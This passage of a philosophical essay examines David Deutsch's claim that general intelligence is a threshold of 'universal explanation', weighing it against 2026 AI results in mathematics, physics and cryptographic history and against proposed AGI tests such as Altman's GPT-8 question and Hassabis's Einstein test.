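Deutsch's argument also has a more general problem. A doctoral supervisor chooses a problem, teaches the methods and says when to keep going, yet if the student finds a proof, nobody credits it entirely to the supervisor. Deutsch himself thinks that a learner does the difficult part of learning, and he would not credit Einstein's theories to Einstein's genes. He could answer that a student, unlike a program, is free to reject the problem. That may be true, but a system with no say in its goals could still have new ideas about how to reach them.

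Some prompts from July 2026 illustrate this division of labour. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model largely did the research itself, while people supplied the direction, the computing and a great deal of checking. Willison (2026) reproduced some of the prompts. In one, the user complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the user told the model not to change its targets and to look for something worth publishing.

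The researcher who wrote those messages made a contribution, because the model might have given up without them. But the messages contain nothing about how to break HAWK. Deutsch's argument works for the arbitrage machine because its owner has an idea about trading that nobody else has. The researcher's idea was about what the model could do, so the ideas about cryptography had to come from somewhere else.

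### What AI proved in 2026

The first of the year's major mathematical results was about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given $n$ dots on a sheet of paper, what is the largest number of pairs that can be exactly an inch apart? A row of dots an inch apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives almost $2n$, since each inner dot has four neighbours and each pair belongs to two dots.

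Shrinking the grid improves on this. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, each inner dot has 12 others exactly an inch away. Four are five steps along a row or column. The other eight are three steps one way and four the other, which is also an inch because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. That makes nearly $6n$ pairs if the grid is large. With other spacings, the multiple keeps rising as the number of dots grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ was large enough.

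An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, it found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that they reach $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$. No square grid gives that many pairs, whatever its spacing, so the model had to abandon the kind of arrangement that mathematicians had thought was close to the best. Mathematicians whom Alberto quotes called the result outstanding and took it as evidence that AI can have original and ingenious ideas. Although Erdős posed the question, the model's answer was the opposite of what most of them had believed.

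In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of what was new in the proof came from people, much as Deutsch would expect. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of their own that needs no outside force.

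The October results are harder to attribute to human hints. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mint reports that the French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from his area among the 372. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A prompt that states a problem and asks for a solution cannot contain the ideas behind hundreds of different proofs. The model had learned from centuries of human mathematics, as human mathematicians also do.

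Then, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao had thought that even the best people working with AI would need until at least 2050 for a genuine advance on the hypothesis, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent checks, and that all the main ones succeeded. A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones, also appeared in November.

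VentureBeat points out that people still set the agenda for this work and supplied the initial strategies. This description fits Alpöge's work with Claude better than the October manuscripts, where the strategy for most problems was a single prompt.

### Is a proof an explanation?

A proof can establish that something is true without showing why. For example, one way to prove that AND and OR gates can't make a staircase light is to feed every pair of the builder's six functions into each kind of gate, 72 combinations in all, and check that nothing new comes out. Another is to show that turning on an input of these gates never turns the output off. Both proofs are correct, but the first has almost no reach, while the second also works for a thousand switches, where there would be too many combinations for anyone to check.

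A computer can check either kind of proof, so a successful check doesn't tell us which kind we have. The first version of the Riemann proof was not much of an explanation by Deutsch's standard. Alpöge himself said the Lean code was "full of garbage", and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. More than 99 per cent of the original could be removed without affecting the result. A proof with that many unnecessary parts is easy to vary, although changing a single symbol in a necessary part might well break it.

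The shorter proof may be different. Defector says that winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, are starting to understand it. If they find an idea in it that makes the theorem intelligible, they will not have invented that idea, just as the grandmasters did not invent AlphaZero's ideas. It would be a little odd to say that an explanation didn't exist until a person understood it. But the proof might instead turn out to be a huge, well-organised list.

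Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Several recent statements hold that the purpose of mathematics is for people to develop understanding through slow, contemplative work. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries, but he also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject. Mathematics could also lose a source of new questions, according to Defector, because mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and a machine that settles the old ones in days removes that struggle.

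Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos *3Blue1Brown*, described two ways of solving a famous problem in a conversation with Patel. One is to connect fields that already exist. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the numbers at the heart of the Riemann hypothesis, and Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. That discovery depended on the two happening to talk at the same institute, but a language model has read both literatures and doesn't need that luck. The other way is to build new theory, which Sanderson calls building a new mountain. The proof of Fermat's last theorem connected the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms, which mathematicians had to spend generations developing before anyone could ask how they were related. Sanderson considers this a different skill, and he did not think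 AI had shown it.

People are also slow to recognise this skill. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that the value of an idea often shows only through "the test of time", because it depends on what others later do with it. Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun was simpler than Ptolemy's but at first much less accurate, since astronomers had spent over a thousand years adjusting Ptolemy's. Anyone comparing only their predictions would have chosen Ptolemy's. The ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus had also argued that the earth goes round the sun. His critics said that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838, some 2,000 years later.

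Even a clear experimental result may leave people unsure what they have learned. The physicist Michael Nielsen discussed an example with Patel. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth moves through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Their result ruled out only some theories of the ether, though textbooks often present it as having disproved the ether and led Einstein to relativity. Michelson believed in the ether for the rest of his life, and Einstein later wasn't sure whether he had known about the result when he developed relativity.

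Nobody can yet tell whether the AI systems of 2026 have produced a concept as fruitful as Copernicus's. Such a concept might look unimpressive now and would be hard to pick out. Tao thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, leaving scientists with thousands of theories and no good way to sort them.

This uncertainty supports Deutsch less than one might expect. Hardly any human mathematicians have founded a new field, yet Deutsch counts all of them as universal explainers. Someone who says that an AI isn't creative because it hasn't founded one is applying a standard that most creative people don't meet either.

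### Where did the seeds come from?

The clearest example of an AI system explaining something concerns a small historical mystery about the codes that protect secure connections on the internet.

Many of these codes depend on elliptic curves, and in 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a recommended set. Each curve came with a seed, a string of 160 binary digits. Anyone could put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, and get part of the curve's formula. This was meant to show that nobody had chosen the formula by hand. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected it of trying one seed after another until it found a curve that only it could break.

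The favourite explanation came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds. He recalled making them by hashing a joke, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and then forgetting the exact words. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. In 2023, after Solinas died, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could find the words.

This conjecture was testable but very easy to vary. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda warned that the sentence might or might not end with a full stop. It probably contained a counter, which could be in decimal or binary. It might mention a second person, there might be a different sentence for each curve, or Solinas might have hashed the hash. Every failed guess left countless others to try, and no number of failures could show that there had never been a sentence.

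In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to find out how the NSA had made the seeds, and gave it no hints. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model set the joke aside and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It then wrote a program to compare the seeds with 34 possible combinations of such generators.

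One of these involved lrand48, a function in the C programming language's standard library that produces numbers of 31 binary digits. A program that stores them in 32-digit slots leaves a zero at the front of each slot, and several seeds had zeros in exactly those places. The probability of this happening by chance was one in 5,810. If that figure was for a single combination, the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 34 attempts would raise the chance of some such match to as much as one in 171. At this stage the model had only a promising clue.

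It then worked out what else would have to be true. A generator of this kind isn't really random. It holds an internal number of 48 binary digits, and each new number follows from the last by a fixed rule:

$$x_{\text{next}} = (25214903917\,x + 11) \bmod 2^{48}$$

The rule also works in reverse, so if the guess was right, it should be possible to recover $x$ from a seed and run the generator back to the moment somebody started it. This was difficult for the five best-known curves because the original program had kept only eight binary digits from each number. The model used a standard algorithm for reconstructing hidden numbers from partial information, and ran the generator backwards.

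Programmers often start a random number generator from the computer's clock, which counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970. The model recovered ten starting numbers, all of which correspond to times between May 1997 and April 1998, when Solinas was making the curves. The starting number can represent any second in a span of 136 years, so ten mistaken reconstructions would be very unlikely to all fall within those 11 months.

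The decisive test was to run the whole procedure forwards. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports independently rewriting it. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997 and its output is cut into 160-bit pieces, the 1,842nd piece is exactly the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Six starting times reproduce ten published seeds in this way. Even trying every second of 1997 and 1998, and roughly the first 7,000 pieces from each, would give only about a 3 in $10^{37}$ chance of matching a particular seed by luck.

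Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". The discovery is modest, but it meets Deutsch's definition of an explanation. It accounts for the published seeds, which people can see, by a program they cannot see, which somebody ran on a forgotten computer in 1997. It is hard to vary, since moving the start time by one second would produce seeds that don't match the published ones. It also has some reach, because it rules out a method two researchers had described by which the NSA might have rigged a curve. That method required choosing freely among some $2^{70}$ seeds, and Valsorda calculates that anyone limited to clock times would have had barely $2^{30}$.

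The explanation also raises new problems, as Popper said good explanations should. In Valsorda's reconstruction, 21 candidates pass all the known tests for a good curve, but only ten of them appear in the standards. Nobody knows why Solinas skipped the others. The model also failed to account for the seed of one lesser-known curve.

Nobody gave the model a list of possible causes to search, which weakens any objection from Deutsch that it worked like the learner with the box and its eight rules. It had to come up with the idea of checking random number generators, when the people searching for the joke had spent three years on sentences. A better objection is that the hidden cause was of a familiar kind. Starting a generator from the clock was a common habit, and the model must have been trained on many examples of it. That limits what the case can show about how far the ability extends,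 for instance to discovering new kinds of cause. But the answer is still an explanation, because the owner of the dark lamp was also explaining when she thought of a broken wire, and she had certainly heard of broken wires before.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Other experiments have found AI systems that predict well and explain nothing. People were in the same position for most of the history of astronomy. Tao's example is Kepler, who knew the distances and periods of six planets and found a rule that fits them all. If $a$ is a planet's distance from the sun, measured in distances from the earth to the sun, and $T$ is its year, measured in earth years, then

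$$T^2 = a^3.$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth is. By Kepler's third law, its year should last $\sqrt{5.2^3}$, or about 11.9, Earth years, which it does. The astronomer Johann Bode had a rule for the planets' distances from the sun. It predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers later found Ceres, and it placed Uranus at 19.6 times Earth's distance, when the true figure is 19.2. But it placed Neptune, which was discovered later, at 38.8, when the true figure is 30.1. Tao calls Bode's rule a numerical fluke.

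Before the discovery of Neptune, both rules looked good, and neither came with a reason. Newton supplied one for Kepler's. If the sun pulls each planet with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, the rule follows, and it takes the form

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun and $G$ is a constant of nature. Kepler's version has no $M$ in it. Newton's shows what to change for the moons of Jupiter, which is to put in Jupiter's mass instead.

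Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether an AI system would take the same step in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network of the kind used in language models on the orbits of simulated planets until it could predict their next positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned many separate rules for continuing an orbit, rather than a single account of what keeps a planet in orbit.

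Ziming Liu and colleagues soon replied with *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They changed how the network handled positions and added noise to its training data. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, roughly as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, it developed an internal representation of Newton's gravitational force.

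Deutsch's argument about credit applies well here. The researchers built in the assumption that a planet's next movement depends only on its present state, which is a large part of Newton's way of thinking. The network found the force, but people had ruled out the easier way to predict the movement.

Neither experiment shows much about the systems that did the mathematics of 2026. A network trained only to continue orbits has no problem to solve beyond predicting the next position, and it was never asked for a reason. When Claude was asked for one, it guessed at an unseen cause and worked out how to test the guess. Language models are trained on texts about Newton, so a fair test of whether one could discover gravity would have to keep the answer out of its training, perhaps by using only texts from before 1687.

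Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this unacceptable, 72news.ru reports, because the whole point of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes for tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, and thinks AI systems may turn out to be those tools.

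### Set problems and checkable answers

In each of the successes of 2026, a person chose the problem and there was a reliable way to tell whether the answer was right. Lean checks proofs, and anyone can compare a reconstructed seed with the published one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), notes that many people attribute AI's rapid gains in mathematics and coding to the ease of checking results there, and he sees little improvement in most other jobs. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields.

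This is the best case that a sceptic of present AI can make, and it fits Deutsch's description of an AGI as a program with no fixed test of success. But it is awkward for Deutsch. A system that has new ideas only when someone sets it a problem with a checkable answer has real but bounded creativity, which Deutsch says cannot exist. To keep his threshold, he has to either deny that these systems explain anything, which is hard to reconcile with the curve seeds, or accept that some of them have crossed it.

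Critics of the sceptics complain that they keep moving the boundary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He says that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Now that it has, some say that nobody ever doubted it could, and name a different milestone. Patel says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

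Moving a boundary can be reasonable if someone gives a reason for the new one and commits to it before the next result arrives. When Patel first interviewed Sanderson, he asked whether a machine that could win Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be an AGI. Sanderson correctly predicted that it would turn out to be one more benchmark. Deutsch committed himself when he named the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof leaves him much less room to move the boundary. Ord's condition, that AI should ask a powerful question, is also a proper commitment, provided that people can agree on what counts as one.

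Patel has changed his mind about how soon AI will match people. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI may be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was one of his main reasons. He accepts Ord's observation but points out that AI solved a million-dollar problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He thinks AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does, because the companies want a new training method to work, whether or not anyone knows why it does.

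His forecast therefore depends mostly on know-how, and it could come true even if Deutsch is right about explanation. Patel also doesn't think that current systems are general intelligences. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits their usefulness at work. A person in a new job picks up unwritten rules and gets better over months. If present systems cannot do that, they lack something that every human explainer has, even though one of these systems needed less than half an hour to find out what the NSA's computer had been doing in August 1997.

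## Could a test show that a mind is a universal explainer?

The model that traced the curve seeds explained one thing, but a universal explainer must be able to explain everything that has an explanation. Written out, the claim that a mind is universal is that

*for every explanation, there is some amount of time and memory with which the mind could understand it.*

Examples can't confirm that a mind can explain everything that can be explained, because a mind that has explained a thousand things might have a limit just beyond them, or very far beyond them. Archimedes' system for naming numbers, for example, eventually runs out, but someone testing it by writing out larger and larger numbers at one digit a second would need about 2.5 billion years just to write one number past the limit.

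The words "some amount" make the claim equally hard to refute. A mind that fails a test this year might succeed in ten years, or it might have failed because it lacked background knowledge or interest in the question. Examiners also sometimes mark correct answers wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong in physics tests, and found that only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in another test. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), physicists at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained mistakes.

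Choosing the questions at random would help a little. A mind that could explain only 99 per cent of things would have a 37 per cent chance of answering 100 random questions without a failure, but only a 5 per cent chance of answering 300. But nobody can pick at random from all the explanations there are. Examiners ask questions they can think of and mark answers they can follow, so if human understanding has a limit, no exam written by people will test anything beyond it.

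The claim that present AI systems create no explanations is much easier to test, since one agreed example of an AI system creating an explanation would refute it. To refute the threshold claim, a critic would also have to find something that the same system could never explain, as with the crows and the magnet.

People would also have to agree on what counts as explaining. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* quotes the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who finds Deutsch's standard circular. To tell whether an explanation is hard to vary, we have to know whether an altered version would still explain the facts. But for Deutsch, explaining the facts means explaining them well, and an explanation does that only if it is hard to vary. This circularity is a problem for a definition, but it matters less in clear cases such as the explanation of the curve seeds.

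### Why Deutsch rejects exams

Deutsch thinks no test of behaviour can identify an AGI. A tester can check a chess program because everyone knows what it is supposed to do. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch says an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one. It could invent a different game, or refuse to show that it can play at all. A tester who saw it lose could not tell whether it was unable to win or didn't want to.

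He imagines a school that teaches disobedience, with daily lessons and an exam at the end of term, where pupils might earn extra credit for not attending. He also rejects the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. He sees no reason to expect that a program that keeps the judge guessing for longer is closer to being a person. He suspects that testing an AGI while developing it could be counterproductive and immoral, as he thinks testing is in the education of children.

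These are good reasons to learn little from a failure, but they don't show that a success would mean nothing. A pianist who plays a Chopin étude in an exam can certainly play the piano, even if other pianists might refuse to take it. Deutsch answers that machines can imitate human speech and reasoning without thinking, so outputs alone cannot prove intelligence, as Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports. He said on *Strange Loop* that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper, not something "in the machine". It would explain what general intelligence is, so that people could write a program with that property and know why it was an AGI.

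A theory can make a test conclusive when the test would otherwise show very little. Suppose a sealed box has opened on each of eight pulls. Hidden catches might be counting the pulls and jam the lid on the ninth. Ten two-position catches have 1,024 arrangements, enough to let the box open a thousand times and then jam. A sealed box could hold even more catches, so no number of pulls can show that it will always open. But suppose someone takes off the back and finds only three of these catches, whose next arrangement depends only on their present one. Three catches have eight arrangements, so if the box opens eight times in a row, they have either been through every arrangement or started to repeat, and the box will never jam.

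With a theory of general intelligence, we might similarly be able to tell whether a program that had failed needed more time or had no way of forming the idea. But such a theory would be a conjecture too, and people would have to test it by building the program and watching what it did. People also recognised each other as thinkers long before anyone had such a theory. Deutsch partly accepts this, since he shares Turing's supposition that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", though he calls this only a partial ability.

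### What Altman asked

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that his host asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity and "could tell you its story". Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model's story would include how it solved the problem, what problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. Its output would still look like a language model's, but it really would have solved the problem. Altman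 asked whether this would convince Deutsch, who replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch agreed that a solution and a story together would be enough. He did not say that an AGI would have to solve quantum gravity, which no human has done, or that a solution without the story would convince him.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. Deutsch can answer that, on the threshold view, only a universal explainer can explain anything at all, so one real explanation is enough to show universality. On the degree view, the same success would show deep creativity in physics but leave open how creative the model is in other fields. The two sides would draw different conclusions from a pass, so the test cannot settle whether there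 is a threshold.

Deutsch's answer is harder to reconcile with what he says about outputs, since the model's theory and its story would both be outputs. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish an exam, where somebody decides in advance which answers will count as correct, from a judgement made afterwards. Nobody could decide in advance which story would be correct. Listeners would have to ask whether the story was the best explanation of where the theory came from, or whether the model had copied the main idea or its operators had supplied it. Deutsch says that we judge people in the same way. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying: "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story."

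If this is what he means, his two positions are consistent, but his rejection of behavioural tests is weaker than it sounds. It would rule out a fixed marking scheme but still allow people to learn from a machine's behaviour whether it can think.

Publishing the test has also made it less useful. A company that wants to pass it can now train a model to work on quantum gravity and give a good account of why it chose that problem. Even without such training, a model might pick the problem because it has read about Altman's question.

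### Why the choice of problem matters

In the same response to Altman's test, quoted by The Decoder, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning a given motivation into action. This follows from his view that a thinker can criticise and replace its own goals. It also fits with why he often credits people with what their programs find, since a person who picks the problem has done part of the work.

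Some physicists also think AI systems are worst at choosing problems. The News International reports that John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he says interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

In November 2026, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, a real attempt to compare with the one Altman imagined. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, started from the surfaces that light traces out as it spreads from a point. He solved the equations that restrict gravity on those surfaces, then turned the remaining quantities into quantum ones. For one process, in which a pair of gravitons appears and disappears, he got a finite answer where the usual approximation gives an infinite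 one. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months.

In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) replied that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. He proposed three checks for any candidate. It should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting the black hole's microscopic states, but the paper gets the entropy another way. It should keep the symmetry of general relativity, but the paper assumes this symmetry as an axiom. And it should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible, but the paper's argument for this relies on a mathematical object it never constructs. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was more impressed by the amount of work, which he said would have taken years before AI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny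 Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*.

The paper would not have met Altman's conditions even if Oppenheim had found nothing wrong. In October, Chandrasekaran had described how he divides research between himself and AI agents. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he chooses the question, makes the physical assumptions and judges which results matter. The story of why anyone worked on this problem is therefore his rather than the model's.

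If a model did choose a problem itself, we could judge its reasons by Deutsch's own standard, which is whether they are hard to vary. "Quantum gravity is one of the great unsolved problems" is easy to vary, because the same reason would justify working on dozens of other problems. A better reason would be that the model had run into a contradiction while working on something else, and we could check this against records of its work. A plausible account that didn't match the records would be weak evidence of why it chose the problem. People's accounts are not always reliable either, as Einstein's uncertain memory of the Michelson–Morley result shows.

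Freely choosing a problem is good evidence of thought, but it can't be a requirement. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park were certainly thinking, even though they did not choose the Enigma machine as their problem.

Altman's other condition, that the model solved the problem, is also stricter than Deutsch's theory requires. Einstein spent his last thirty years looking for a unified theory and failed, but he was a universal explainer throughout. A new theory would still be an explanation even if it turned out to be false. Success would also be hard to establish. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have sophisticated candidates, such as string theory, but lack experiments to choose between them, so a correct theory from GPT-8 might remain one more candidate for decades.

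### A machine that has never heard of general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he says in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He described the test at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*.

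Researchers could mark the result quite strictly. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives that number without any adjustment. A system trained on texts from 1911 might build a theory to fit this known discrepancy. But general relativity also predicts that starlight passing the sun bends by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Nobody measured this until 1919, so a system that predicted it could not have been fitting its theory to the result.

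It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training texts. A language model called talkie learned only from texts that its makers dated to before 1931, about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 can contain a preface from 1960, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Despite a filter, talkie had picked up information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Willison notes that its makers mention Hassabis's question as a research aim, but talkie itself could not take the test, because general relativity was already 15 years old by 1930. Even in a model with an early enough cutoff, a single footnote about curved space might spoil the result.

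If a system passed and nothing had leaked, it would have created an explanation of enormous reach, and it would be very hard to maintain that such systems only rearrange what people have told them. How much it had done alone would depend on the prompt. If the researchers asked for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, they would have chosen the problem for it. Einstein had also published part of the answer by 1911, including the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally and an estimate of the bending of starlight that was half the correct value.

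It would also matter who recognised the right theory. If the system produced 10,000 theories and the researchers picked out the one that matched Einstein's, the system would have guessed the theory but left the criticism to them. To pass fairly, it would have to reject the other 9,999 itself.

Failing the test would show much less. Well over a billion people were alive in 1911, and hardly any of them came close to general relativity, though Deutsch counts them all as universal explainers. *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports a similar objection from Elon Musk, who said that the test describes superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. A system might also fail because it had too little training text or because the text was of poor quality. In experiments by talkie's makers, training on standard automatic transcriptions of old pages gave only 30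 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing.

Early attempts have failed. A project called Machina Mirabilis limited an AI system to knowledge from the beginning of the twentieth century, and the system did not find relativity or quantum physics, according to Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*. Another model, GPT-1900, got more help. Its base learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its makers then trained it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as radioactive decay. The makers already knew which observations would overturn the old physics, so the model did not have to find the problem.

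### Could anything refute the hypothesis?

The essay that quotes Bradley also argues that no possible observation could refute the universal explainer hypothesis. If an AI system produced what looked like explanations on every subject, Deutsch could say that it was only imitating them. The podcaster Brett Hall replied that falsifiable theories are "a dime a dozen" and that demanding falsifiability in philosophy is "a grave error". He added that the rule "scientific explanations should be falsifiable" is not itself falsifiable.

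Hall is right that people can judge a theory they can't test. Popper thought people could criticise a philosophical theory by asking what problem it is meant to solve and whether it does so better than its rivals. Deutsch told Naval that questions about AGI are settled by argument, not proof. But the essay fairly answers that calling a claim philosophy does not change what it predicts about physical systems.

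The author's example of such a prediction is that no system other than a person will ever achieve open-ended explanation. This predicts nothing, because Deutsch's definition would count any system that achieved open-ended explanation as a person.

Other parts of Deutsch's position do make predictions. He expects that no animal or present AI system will create an explanation. He also expects that a computer could simulate anything a brain does, so evidence of the special physics that Penrose looks for would count against him.

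If the threshold claim is right, AI systems should not become able to explain things in one subject after another. Suppose one generation of models could explain things only in mathematics, the next also in chemistry, and the next also in history, and no amount of time, memory or teaching let any of them explain things in other subjects. No single failure would refute Deutsch, but a long series like this would be hard to explain if there were a threshold.

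The no-limit claim is the hardest to test. The podcast episode *Is the Universal Explainer Hypothesis Falsifiable?* discusses whether people's inability to understand language models refutes it. Even Talkie, a fairly small model, has 13 billion adjustable numbers. Reading them at one a second would take about 400 years, so lack of time may be the only reason nobody understands them all.

Someone who believes in universality could make the claim testable by saying how much time is enough. For example, "Any healthy adult who wants to can learn quantum mechanics in ten years of good teaching" is a risky prediction. A school could recruit adults who did badly on literacy tests but were eager to learn physics, teach them for ten years, and give them problems they had never seen. If most of them succeeded, Deutsch's explanation of why people differ would look much stronger. If most of them kept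 trying and still failed, he could say they needed twenty years, but he would have to explain why other people need only three or four.

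## What does the answer change for defining general intelligence and personhood?

Nobody has tried the ten-year physics school, so people have to define general intelligence without knowing whether Deutsch is right. Most of them treat it as a matter of degree. Some also set a threshold and call everything above it AGI, but they put it where it is useful, usually near human ability. They don't claim that abilities jump at that point the way the range of circuits a builder can make jumps when the builder gets a NOT gate.

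### Scoring a mind on every possible task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers the broadest scale, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, such as a person, a cat or a program, and an environment responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

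Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

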